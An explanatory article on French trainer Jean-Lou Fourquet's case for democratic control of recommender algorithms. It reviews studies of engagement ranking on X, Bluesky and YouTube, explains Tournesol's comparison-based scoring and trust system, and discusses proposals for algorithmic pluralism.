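# Jean-Lou Fourquet on regulating recommender algorithms in France and Europe

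## Who is Jean-Lou Fourquet, and what does he say recommender algorithms do?

Jean-Lou Fourquet is a French trainer and online content creator who argues that recommender algorithms should come under democratic control. A recommender algorithm is software that selects and ranks the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. YouTube's home page, TikTok's stream of clips and LinkedIn's news feed all use one. Fourquet wrote *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms", 2024) with the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. The European Union already regulates large platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022 and AI systems under the AI Act of 2024, and both laws apply in France.

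Julien Devaureix (2026) gives the fullest account of Fourquet's career in *La bataille des flux*, a two-part interview for the independent podcast Sismique. He introduces Fourquet as president of Tournesol, a non-profit association co-founded by Hoang that recommends videos according to contributors' judgements. Before the interview, Fourquet had spent three years as a columnist on the attention economy for *Arrêt sur images*, a French media criticism website. He teaches, gives talks and runs a YouTube channel, Après la bière ("After the beer"). He also co-founded Lyfe Catalyst, a business venture to support what Devaureix calls the digital transition. According to Devaureix, Fourquet devotes much of his work to helping individuals, himself included, take back control of their digital lives.

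Fourquet has worked as an explainer and campaigner and has done no academic research on platforms, so his claims about harm depend on other people's studies. His publisher, his podcast host and the organisers of his talks wrote the statements of his position traced below. His own words are in the book he co-wrote, his columns, his videos and nearly two hours of recorded conversation with Devaureix.

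### From prediction to feed

A video platform holds far more videos than anyone could look through, so its software usually narrows the choice in stages. A fast, rough filter first cuts the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as new uploads from channels the user follows, videos watched by people with similar histories, and videos close in topic to the last one watched. A machine-learning model trained on records of past behaviour then predicts how the user would react to each candidate, with estimates such as the chance of a click, the minutes of viewing that would follow, and the chance of a comment or a share. A formula combines these estimates into one score. The software shows the highest-scoring videos first, usually with some adjustment so that one channel does not take every slot.

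Engagement is the general name for the activity that these estimates concern: watch time, clicks, shares, comments. Platforms commonly train their recommenders to increase it. A simple engagement score might look like this:

score = (chance of a click × minutes watched after a click) + (weight × chance of a comment)

Suppose a user has been reading about pension reform and two videos reach the final list, one of an economist going through the figures and one of two commentators shouting at each other about who is robbing whom. The numbers below are invented. The weight of 10 means the platform's engineers count one comment as ten minutes of viewing.

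| | Economist's explainer | Commentators' quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 6% | 10% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 4 | 7 |
| Expected minutes | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Comment chance × weight of 10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.26 | 0.85 |

The quarrel ranks first, and 0.46 points of its 0.59-point lead come from expected viewing time. If the platform showed each video to a million such users, they would watch about 700,000 minutes of the quarrel and about 240,000 minutes of the explainer. A company that sells advertising has an obvious reason to prefer the quarrel.

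No term in this formula measures how divisive or accurate a video is. A calm tutorial that drew as many clicks and comments as the quarrel and held people for nine minutes would score higher. The organisers of Fourquet's Luxembourg talks sum up the book as an analysis of how recommenders favour divisive and sensational content. That is partly a claim about people, because it holds only to the extent that anger and sensation keep viewers longer than the alternatives do, which has to be tested by experiment.

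Engineers could reverse the order without changing any predictions by adding a term for how informative a video is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the explainer scores 0.9 and the quarrel 0.2, the explainer moves ahead once the weight on the new term passes about 0.84. But someone has to choose that weight and assign those scores. At present a platform's own staff make nearly all such choices, mostly out of public view, and I think the political question lies in these choices.

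Engineers train the next version of the model on records that include the views the quarrel gets in the top slot, and video-makers who follow their own statistics learn which titles and tones attract viewers. David Chavalarias, a French mathematician who studies social networks, explains in Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026) that platforms' interfaces filter both what information people can reach and who receives their messages. Someone with ten thousand followers may therefore reach a few hundred of them, or a million strangers, depending on the scores.

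### The diagnosis in the book

Tallandier published the 368-page book on 21 March 2024. In its summary, the publisher calls the subject "the civilisational issue of the century" and says people have looked away from it for a decade. According to the summary, Hoang and Fourquet hold that the only aim of recommenders is to capture as much of people's available time as possible and make the most profit from it, whatever the consequences. The consequences listed include isolation, compulsive use of social networks, worsening mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred. On this account, multinationals or authoritarian states control the systems and have gravely weakened democracy and human rights with them. The summary ends with a path towards more democratic algorithms and a more resilient society.

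Many researchers support the commercial part of this. In *Pay Attention*, Michel and Gandon describe a market that has turned attention into advertising money for some 70 years, and argue that over the last two decades web platforms have used psychology, sociology and neuroscience to capture attention on an unprecedented scale. The Quebec research group LabCMO (2026) likewise links the visibility of content to business models that depend on attention and data, while stressing the continuities with older media.

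The book's vocabulary reflects those continuities. Tallandier's summary uses the phrase "temps de cerveau disponible" (available brain time), which many older French readers know. Patrick Le Lay, then head of the television channel TF1, used it in 2004 to describe what his channel sold to Coca-Cola. The trade in attention is therefore older than the recommender. But a recommender lets a platform rank its catalogue afresh for each user and measure each reaction, whereas a television channel picks one programme for the whole country at eight in the evening.

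The publisher's claim that profit is the "sole" motive is harder to defend. Platforms also demote or remove posts, respond to advertisers' objections and obey court orders, and some of this reduces viewing time. The claim also conflicts with the charge about authoritarian states, because a ranking that a government influences to spread its message no longer serves only profit. Both charges could be true of different platforms, or of the same one at different times, but the first needs evidence from advertising accounts and engagement weights, while the second needs signs of political interference.

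The harms also differ in kind. Compulsive use involves one person and a feed, while mass harassment needs a crowd that chooses to take part, and information warfare needs an organised sender who exploits the ranking. A recommender might be the main cause of compulsive use but only intensify the other two. Tallandier's blurb calls all of these harms "well identified", but the research is more uneven than that.

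### From the podcast to the classroom

Fourquet's traceable appearances after the book date from 2026. Devaureix interviewed Fourquet on 9 February and released both parts on 31 March, for a general audience that had recently heard an episode with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Devaureix presents the interview as a return to basics. He writes that information shapes perceptions, opinions and ultimately collective decisions, and that it is never neutral because someone or something always filters and orders it. Humans did that work for a long time and have now largely handed it to algorithms.

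This starting point is milder than the book's title. If filtering is unavoidable, the complaint has to be about who filters and by what logic, rather than the filtering itself. Devaureix asks his guest about both, and whether other arrangements would suit a democracy better.

The next dated event took place on Wednesday 17 June 2026 at the UniPop people's university in Belval, Luxembourg. CITIM, a documentation centre on development and global justice, organised it, and entry was free. The local events guide Supermiro listed it twice, as *AI versus democracy* and as *The Attention War with Jean-Lou Fourquet* (2026). The listings have the same date, starting time and venue, and nearly identical texts, so they almost certainly describe one talk.

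CITIM opens by arguing that although artificial intelligence is widely discussed, few people question its prescriptive role, meaning its power to steer what they choose. Some knowingly embrace that role when they ask AI to recommend a television series or a holiday destination. They tend to overlook it in social media feeds, even though these supply the "informational diet" that European citizens draw on when they decide important matters for their country.

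This is partly right, because people who ask a chatbot a question know that a machine is answering, while people who scroll may not notice that anything was selected for them. Recommenders also get less attention in the debate on platforms, which, according to *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, has concentrated heavily on moderation algorithms. Those remove posts or make them less visible, whereas recommenders amplify them. The communication scholar Romain Badouard calls the platforms' underlying power historically new, since they decide who gets exposed to what without deciding who speaks. Lawmakers have not entirely neglected recommenders, though, as the Digital Services Act already places duties on platforms' recommender systems.

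CITIM's second argument is that Europeans depend on American or Chinese multinationals for their ability to inform themselves. Among the platforms it names, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, Google owns YouTube, and the Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok. CITIM also accuses the leaders of these firms of indifference to the planet's ecological limits and of open, radical opposition to collective and democratic decision-making.

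The emphasis here has shifted since 2024. In its summary of the book, Tallandier accuses the owners of pursuing profit with contempt for the consequences. In its announcement, CITIM also specifies their nationality, describes them as hostile to democratic decisions, and adds an ecological charge. The difference matters in practice because a company that only wants money should respond to fines or to a change in what advertisers will pay for, whereas an owner who objects to democratic decisions as such might accept the losses. Moving ownership to Europe would address the worry about dependence but leave the engagement formula unchanged. How far Fourquet himself shares the sharper criticism is uncertain, because CITIM wrote the announcement and has its own interest in ecology and global justice.

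The other Luxembourg talk, "Teaching in 2026: mission impossible?", takes the subject into education. Luxembourg City's notice, *Enseigner en 2026*, gives no day or month, so the talk could have come before or after the June event. Its organisers describe Fourquet as a specialist in the "guerre de l'attention", the war for attention that large technology companies wage on "us".

That last word limits the phrase to one of its two meanings. The phrase can mean that technology companies compete with one another for people's time, but the organisers make users the opponent. Only the first meaning explains why a company has trouble backing down alone. If one platform gives watch time less weight, its users may spend some of their time on a rival platform instead. That is an argument for rules that bind all platforms at once.

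The organisers are concerned about concentration in the classroom. They write that studies agree that the war for attention weakens concentration and encourages apathy, and that young people suffer most because their brains are still developing. They promise methods for winning back "available brain time", a phrase that also appears in the book's summary. Fourquet was to suggest ways to restore a taste for learning and to get used to the frustration of intellectual effort. The organisers also call for solidarity, sobriety and slowness in place of immediacy and individualism.

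This is probably not a turn towards education, since Fourquet already worked as a trainer and Devaureix describes practical help for individuals as a large part of his work. The emphasis has changed, though. The book's summary and the June announcement treat the feed as a public system that citizens ought to govern, while the teaching talk treats it as a condition that teachers and pupils have to cope with in the meantime. The talk's advice is attractive because teachers can follow it without waiting for the EU or YouTube to act, but it does not change the weights in the ranking formula, which is what Tournesol aims to do.

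## Does the evidence support his account of the harm?

Hoang and Fourquet claim that ranking by engagement promotes divisive content, that this content changes what users think or feel, and that feeds damage attention and mental health. These three claims need different kinds of evidence. The organisers of Fourquet's teaching talk add that the young suffer most. Almost all the strong experiments recruited Americans, and several took place around the 2024 presidential election, so they provide only indirect evidence about France.

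### What engagement ranking promotes

To measure what a ranking adds, researchers have to know what the same person would have seen without it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts picked by the platform's ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all of them in random order. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much values vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75.

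Users' choice of whom to follow cannot explain this, because the comparison tweets came from accounts they had chosen to follow. Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than those in the plain list. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the data cover only one point in time.

Milli and colleagues could not change Twitter's ranking, but researchers could build their own on Bluesky, a smaller network with an open architecture. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a newest-first feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before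 the vote and nearly 80% after it. Bluesky's users lean left, but the team knew exactly which ranking rule each person had.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests one way this happens. The researchers surveyed 715 active American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the mismatch appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seem to have weighed heavily in the ranking. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) is therefore too broad in attributing the result to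 people engaging more with content they disagree with.

The study is observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest source of anger-provoking posts. He said that the company had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had cut such posts roughly tenfold. If he is right, a single weight had a very large effect, and the measurements from autumn 2024 no longer describe X.

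Two findings complicate this account. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore spread hostility largely because it spreads political posts in general. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's two feeds in 2023 and found that entertainment accounts gained more in the algorithmic feed (9 percentage points) than political activists did (6 points), while news organisations lost more than 15 points.

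### YouTube and the filter bubble

The best French evidence concerns YouTube, where Fourquet publishes his own videos. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues sent automated browsers through the site's French News section more than 12,000 times between 17 January and 10 April 2022, the day of the presidential election's first round. Each browser started with no viewing history, watched a random video for about five minutes and let autoplay choose four more. Among 1.31 million recommendations, politicians of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, and YouTube's own creators did better than established journalism. Press and radio fared worst, while television channels kept some advantage.

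Personal taste cannot explain that pattern because the browsers had no preferences, but the supply of videos could explain part of it. A politician who uploads often and draws large audiences will appear often under many possible rankings, and the study had no alternative feed for comparison.

American results point to a different bias. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that recommendations led users to increasingly similar content, but found no sign that they led to increasingly extreme content. YouTube nudged users of all political views towards moderately conservative videos. According to *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a commentator's account of what appears to be the same study, 1,639 people used their own accounts, half choosing videos freely and half following a rule such as always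 clicking the second recommendation. Ideological differences between users largely disappeared among those following a rule. The data are from late 2020, earlier than the French data.

This matters for the "filter bubble", the theory that personalised selection closes people off from varied information. If bubbles shrink when people stop choosing, people's choices were creating most of them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* is consistent with this, describing a strong correlation between users' political tastes on YouTube and their tastes elsewhere on the web. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes the wider puzzle, known as the "amplification paradox": audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme videos, yet real users rarely watch them unless they already lean that way. Unlike real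 users, automated browsers accept whatever autoplay serves.

Users' choices don't fully explain what they are shown, though. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, ran 160 automated accounts that all made a fifth of their clicks on news and politics. For the rest, half the accounts clicked on cars, sport and gaming, and the other half on how-to videos and personal blogs. YouTube showed the two groups different political issues, ideological leanings and public figures. Non-political interests were enough to change the political content on offer, and no user could be said to have chosen that change.

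Good evidence supports the claim that engagement ranking promotes divisive content on X and Bluesky, and the evidence for YouTube partly supports it. There is much less evidence that recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step into extremism.

### Opinions and feelings

For some years, the best evidence suggested that exposure to angrier posts didn't change people's minds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and related experiments removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that none of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

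Gauthier and colleagues found a possible reason. They randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. In the algorithmic group, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% in the chronological group.

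Switching the algorithm off changed nothing, even though that comparison had three times as many participants. People newly exposed to the algorithm had started following conservative activists, and those follows remain in place when the feed changes. The 2020 Meta experiment may therefore have removed the algorithm after it had already affected users.

The result may have another explanation, because the people who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, had deliberately chosen it and may react to algorithms differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits without changing the result, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. They also found no effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The experiment is therefore evidence that a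 feed can push opinion in one direction, but not that it divides a country.

Researchers have changed people's hostility by changing how many hostile posts they see. Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week in 2024. When the extension pushed down posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, people warmed to the opposing party by only 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, even though their exposure to these posts fell by 91%. When it inserted more such posts, they cooled by 2.5 points. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points while people were reading, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference.

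Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people and five alternative rankings over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. Together the rankings narrowed the gap in how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 1.5 points and reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence did not change. The team equates the 1.5 points with about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation, though the number of years is that high partly because the yearly rise has been slow.

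Effects this small might understate what rankings do to a society. For example, politicians might learn that insults travel further and write more of them. Everyone would then see more insults, including the control group with the newest-first feed, so comparing the two groups would miss that shared effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own work and the Meta experiments. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how views spread, likewise notes that a new feed algorithm changes how people interact as well as what each person sees.

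*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which participants' choices continually updated the ranking. Rankings that both rewarded engagement and personalised results made audiences more polarised than a neutral ranking did. This feedback loop between choices and rankings can therefore operate under controlled conditions, but the experiments don't establish how strong it is on a platform with millions of users and many other sources of news.

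People may also misjudge one another before their own views change. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed made users see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The evidence partly supports the claim that engagement ranking changes opinions and feelings. Researchers have measured small shifts in some political views and in reactions to opponents, but nobody has shown that feeds polarised a whole country.

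### Attention, mental health and the young

The experiments give some support to the idea that rankings capture users' time. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 82% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. But using a platform more is weak evidence of compulsive use, and even weaker evidence of a reduced ability to concentrate, which none of these experiments measured.

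The results on mental health are mostly null. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from switching the feed in either direction, and Stray and colleagues found none after six months of gentler rankings. Participants in the second study reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the software added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Milli and colleagues found that tweets ranked by engagement made readers angrier in the moment, but also a little happier.

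These averages could hide serious harm to a minority. They are also poor evidence about young people, because the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were about 50 years old on average. And an experiment that reorders posts cannot show how hours of scrolling affect a teenager's sleep or homework, because those hours might do harm whatever order the posts appear in.

Research on younger users in Brussels suggests they are less helpless, at least where information is concerned. *Quand les jeunes instrumentalisent les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux* (Stassart, 2023) reports on a four-year project by UCLouvain and Université Saint-Louis, in which researchers interviewed people aged 15 to 25 and held discussion groups with them. Most knew that algorithms selected the posts they saw, and many tried to influence the selection. Some kept several accounts or regularly unsubscribed from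 channels. Others liked and shared far more than they otherwise would, or played one YouTube video repeatedly, to get more on a subject. Thibault Philippette, one of the project's leaders, concluded that the filter bubble was weaker than the theory implies.

Interviews record only what people say they do, and someone can steer a feed skilfully and still spend too long on it. The same project also found that users don't always take this initiative. The researchers built Alveho, a news site that let users adjust the recommender directly, and asked 23 master's students in communication to visit it daily for a month. The students hardly used the controls, and nearly all said they did not feel competent to use them.

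The claim about attention and mental health is unsettled. The Luxembourg organisers go well beyond this evidence when they state that studies agree on the damage to concentration.

### Does missing data help his case?

Meta took part in the earlier experiments, but its involvement is not needed to explain why they found nothing. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help and got the same null result when they switched the algorithm off. Platforms do hold the records that could answer many of these questions, but this result weakens the argument a campaigner might make that weak findings only reflect what companies allow outsiders to see.

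Independent studies also have limitations. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and a company can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Stray and colleagues could reorder feeds only on desktop computers, although most social media use happens on phones, so they probably underestimated the effect.

Researchers with access to platforms' records could check claims such as Bier's, follow phone use and study teenagers under proper safeguards. If a platform helped run experiments, they could give whole regions different rankings and see whether politicians and video-makers changed what they posted. These studies would test the harms for which the evidence is now weakest, which is a strong argument for outside access. But closed records are not themselves evidence of harm, since outsiders would see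 the same thing whether the records showed severe damage or none. A government might still reasonably act before the results are in, but on attention and mental health it would be acting as a precaution.

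## What does he want to change, and how would the alternative work?

Fourquet and his co-author, Hoang, want to redesign recommenders, not abolish them. According to Tallandier's summary, they consider the design of more democratic algorithms urgent and believe that a "democratic digital transition" is possible. CITIM's Supermiro announcement for one of Fourquet's talks mentions a recommendation system "that serves the public interest", and Luxembourg City uses almost the same phrase for his talk on teaching. None of these texts lists duties that a platform should have. Tournesol, the association Fourquet presides over, is the clearest sign of what he has in mind, because it has built a working alternative and published the mathematics.

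"Democratic" can mean several things here. A platform could keep control of its ranking but disclose it, take responsibility for the harm it causes, and let outsiders test it. Citizens could decide together which videos deserve a wide audience, as Tournesol's contributors try to do. Or each user could choose a ranking from competing suppliers, which is called algorithmic pluralism.

### Disclosing a ranking, testing it and answering for it

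Transparency means that a platform publishes what its recommender optimises. In the invented example of the economist and the quarrelling commentators, the platform would have to disclose that one comment counts as much as ten minutes of viewing, and that accuracy does not count. People could then argue about the weights. They still could not tell that the recommender would rank the quarrel above the economist, because that depends on predictions from a model trained on private records. The disclosure would also go out of date whenever engineers changed a weight.

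An algorithm audit, in which people outside the company test what the software does, fills part of that gap. The researchers who sent automated browsers through YouTube's French news section did their audit without YouTube's help. To study real users, auditors need the platform to give them access to records under privacy safeguards, permission to run test accounts, and ideally a second ranking for comparison.

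Accountability requires someone who must answer for the harm, and a court, regulator or other body that can impose a consequence. It is the hardest of these demands to put into practice, because some harms, unlike a crowd's harassment of a teenager, have no identifiable victim. If two parties' supporters come to like each other slightly less, nobody can point to the person harmed. In such cases, a regulator can more easily ask whether the company looked for the problem and acted on what it found.

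A platform's algorithm can become more transparent without anyone becoming accountable for its effects. Outside researchers tested X's feed, and a former executive disclosed the role of predicted replies, but neither step obliged anyone to answer for the feed's effect. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) criticises today's algorithms as opaque and unilateral and calls their lack of accountability "alarming". Fourquet did not co-write the paper.

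### How Tournesol scores a video

Hoang makes science videos on YouTube. He told VentureBeat, in *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, that making them had led him to worry about recommenders and troll campaigns. He and some friends spent a year building Tournesol in their spare time and created the association in April 2021.

In *Tournesol* (2021), Hoang, Faucon and colleagues describe how a contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one that more people should see. This criterion, "should be largely recommended", is the only one shown by default. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, importance, and whether a video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers. They can skip any criterion or say how confident they are.

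Star ratings would be quicker, but people apply different standards when they give them. A mathematics video with rigorous reviewers could end up with a lower reliability score than a sloppier video whose reviewers were easier to please. Comparisons avoid some of this problem but require more effort from contributors.

A statistical model then turns each person's comparisons into scores. The current version records the slider as a number *r* between −10 (the first video is far better) and +10 (the second is). If a contributor has compared only two videos, the software looks for the scores *a* and *b* that make this quantity as small as possible, where *d* is the gap *a* − *b*:

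ln(sinh(*d*) / *d*) + *r* × *d* / 10 + 0.01 × (*a*² + *b*²)

The first term penalises a wide gap (sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially), and the second favours a gap in the direction the contributor chose. The last term pulls both scores towards zero. If the contributor pushes the slider halfway towards the first video, the scores are about 0.86 and −0.86. If they push it all the way, the scores are 5 and −5, but without the last term the gap would grow without limit. With more videos, the software fits all the comparisons at once, so if someone prefers A to B and B to C, A gets a higher score than C even if they never compared the two.

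These scores are still personal. Someone who compares only excellent documentaries will give the weakest of them a low score, though it may be better than anything another contributor has watched. Tournesol therefore takes the 100 most active contributors who have a minimum level of trust, and aligns everyone else's scale with theirs using the videos that both have compared. It also assumes that people mostly rate good videos, so it sets the zero point to place only about 15% of rated videos below a random YouTube video, a figure based on the team's judgement.

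### Trust and the final vote

One person can open a hundred accounts, so Tournesol weights each account by how much it is trusted. An account starts with full trust, a value of 1, if its owner confirms an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's but not Gmail. Other people gain trust when existing contributors vouch for them. A fully trusted person who vouches for one newcomer passes on about 0.13, so a newcomer needs eight such vouches to reach full trust. Private ratings count half as much as public ones, because outsiders cannot check them.

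The last step combines the contributors' scores for each video. Suppose four people give a video 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth, who wants to promote it, gives it 100. The mean rises from 3 to 22.4. The median, which is the middle score when all five are put in order, stays at 3, even if the fifth person enters a million. An extreme score moves the median no more than a moderately high one does. The 2021 paper calls this principle "one contributor, one unit force".

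Tournesol's rule differs from a plain median in three ways. It weights each score by how much the platform trusts the contributor and by how certain the estimate of that score is, so someone who has compared a video once has less influence than someone who has compared it ten times. It also pulls every result towards zero and lets one full vote move the result by at most 0.1, so a video needs many supporters to score highly. In the example, five full votes could lift the video to no more than 0.5, even though everyone scored it at 2 or above. On the public scale, which runs from −100 to 100, 0.5 appears as 45.

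The remaining difference has political consequences. Tournesol aims for the 20% quantile, the value with a fifth of the votes below it and four-fifths above, so low scores pull four times as hard as high ones. (The formula printed in *Solidago* has the two weights the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the text says the setting favours videos that are "consensually good".) Here is how two invented videos with ten equal votes would fare before the pull towards zero:

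| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | ten scores of 1 | six of 4, four of −4 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1 | 4 |
| 20% quantile | 1 | −4 |

Tournesol puts the divisive video far behind, whereas a median would put it far ahead. This directly addresses the complaint that engagement ranking promotes divisive content. But it also lets a minority of just over a fifth keep a video ranked low. An accurate report on police violence or pesticides may well anger that many people, and the rule treats it the same as a video that angers them because it is false.

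### How many people use it, and who they are

By September 2024, Hoang and colleagues had counted over 10,000 active users, who had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11.

Tournesol also offers a browser extension that adds its recommendations to YouTube's home page, even for people without an account. The more recent figures cover only the Firefox version, which had 1,968 users in December 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026, a fall of 13%. They leave out people who use the extension on Chrome or go straight to the website. The project is still active. *Fight for Us, Not for Them* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, listed Tournesol for a showcase of public-interest technology in Brussels on 23 June 2026. Still, its numbers are tiny beside YouTube's. According to the 2021 paper, people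 watched a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2019, and recommendations accounted for 70% of the viewing.

Who contributes to Tournesol matters more than how many people do. A well-drawn sample of 2,000 people can represent a country, but Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, and its trusted email domains favour people at universities and other established institutions. Email verification "excludes most potential contributors from participating", according to the 2021 paper. Vouching was meant to help, but people tend to vouch for people they know. Tournesol says in the description of its Chrome extension that it needs "a very large panel of citizens", which it lacks. Recruiting contributors by lot and paying them would improve representativeness more than refining the formula again.

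At users' request, the team gives people without trust a small vote, and limits their combined extra weight on any video to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes. Suppose ten fully trusted people like a video and 1,000 fake accounts attack it. The fakes share 3 votes, or 0.003 each. Together they hold 23% of the 13 votes, and a fifth is enough to drag a 20% quantile down. On these settings, a large enough crowd of fakes could override the trusted contributors on any video with fewer than about 13 full trusted votes. The limit on each vote would keep the damage modest, as 3 votes can move the result by at most 0.3.

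Hoang and colleagues tested manipulation with simulated users, some of whom scored videos contrary to the honest majority's tastes. A tight limit on each person's influence protected the results when there were many attackers, while a looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were honest. The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was honest, so it did not test what happens if a government or company recruits people inside a trusted institution. According to the 2021 paper, no algorithm can protect against a malicious majority.

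Tournesol does well by the standards its founders set for platforms. Its code is open, and anyone can download the public comparisons and recalculate the scores. But the association, not the contributors, sets the 20% rule, the list of trusted domains and the value of a vouch, so contributors have more say in judging videos than in designing the voting system. No one has shown that people who follow Tournesol's recommendations become better informed or less hostile. When the team introduced the current system, several active users welcomed it, but the team collected no systematic feedback.

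### A choice of algorithms

The Tournesol association has also backed a broader reform by signing *For Algorithmic Pluralism!*, an open letter in Le Monde on 25 September 2024 that calls for an end to the largest companies' monopoly over online conversation. The heads of Radio France and of Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, signed it too. Fourquet is not in the published list of signatories, so his association's signature suggests he is sympathetic but is not a statement by him.

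The signatories first ask that people be able to configure the systems that recommend and moderate what they see. They also want third parties to be able to offer complementary services on the networks. Under such a rule, someone could keep their YouTube account and subscriptions but let Tournesol, a newspaper or a group of teachers rank the videos. Today Tournesol can only add its suggestions to YouTube's page through an extension.

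To make this possible, the letter calls for "vertical and horizontal interoperability". Vertical interoperability lets an outside service plug into a platform, for instance to supply the ranking. Horizontal interoperability connects rival platforms, so that a person on one network can write to a friend on another, as people already do with email. The model is telecoms, where regulators made the old monopolies open their lines to competitors. The philosopher Anne Alombert, another signatory, had drawn the same parallel six months earlier in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, 2024), a note for France's national digital council. She advocated citizen recommendation algorithms and the "unbundling" of social networks. French regulators had used that term for opening up telephone lines. She also argued that the state should limit the power of platforms before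 it tries to control how citizens use them.

The signatories do not want officials to choose the ranking either, and write that administrative power should not replace economic power. Some of them have a commercial stake, since broadcasters and publishers compete with platforms for audiences and would gain from a feed that favoured journalism. That is a reason to ask what users would get from the proposal, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

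Urbano Reviglio, a media researcher at the European University Institute, signed the letter and then published the most careful criticism of it. In *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms*, Reviglio (2025) accepts that a market in algorithms could push platforms away from engagement and towards people's real interests. But he says the proposal amounts to "algorithmic plurality", meaning several suppliers. In European media policy, pluralism concerns the range of voices that people actually encounter. That range could stay narrow even with many suppliers, because they could all sell feeds that match their customers' existing views.

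The research on YouTube gives this worry some support, because users' own choices seem to cause much of the narrowing there, and a market would add one more choice. A market would also let people who enjoy outrage choose more of it, and others would still have to live with the political results. Tournesol's founders want a common judgement about what deserves wide recommendation, so Tournesol would lose some of its purpose if it were one option among many.

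Reviglio also doubts that the average user would switch, and the evidence is mixed. The Belgian students with an adjustable news site mostly didn't adjust it, but a sizeable minority in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, which takes one click. People may accept a choice between ready-made feeds even if they won't tune one themselves. A law could also make users choose a feed when they open an account, so that the platform's own ranking would no longer be the default.

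Platforms have begun to offer their own controls. Begeek's *Algorithme* reports that in February 2026 Threads added a way for users to tell its algorithm what to show, and that in June Instagram extended its recommendation settings to the main feed. Instagram users still could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. These controls give people some say over topics, but Meta still writes the ranking and decides which requests users can make.

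Alternative suppliers would have to compete with rankings that platforms have spent years refining. Users in the six-month trial of gentler rankings reported a slightly worse experience, and if that is typical, many people would try a public-spirited feed and then return to the platform's own. Outside suppliers might also need to see what their users read and whom they follow, which Reviglio notes could expose more personal data to more companies. A service like Tournesol avoids most of this problem because it can score videos without knowing who is watching, but a feed tailored to each user needs that information.

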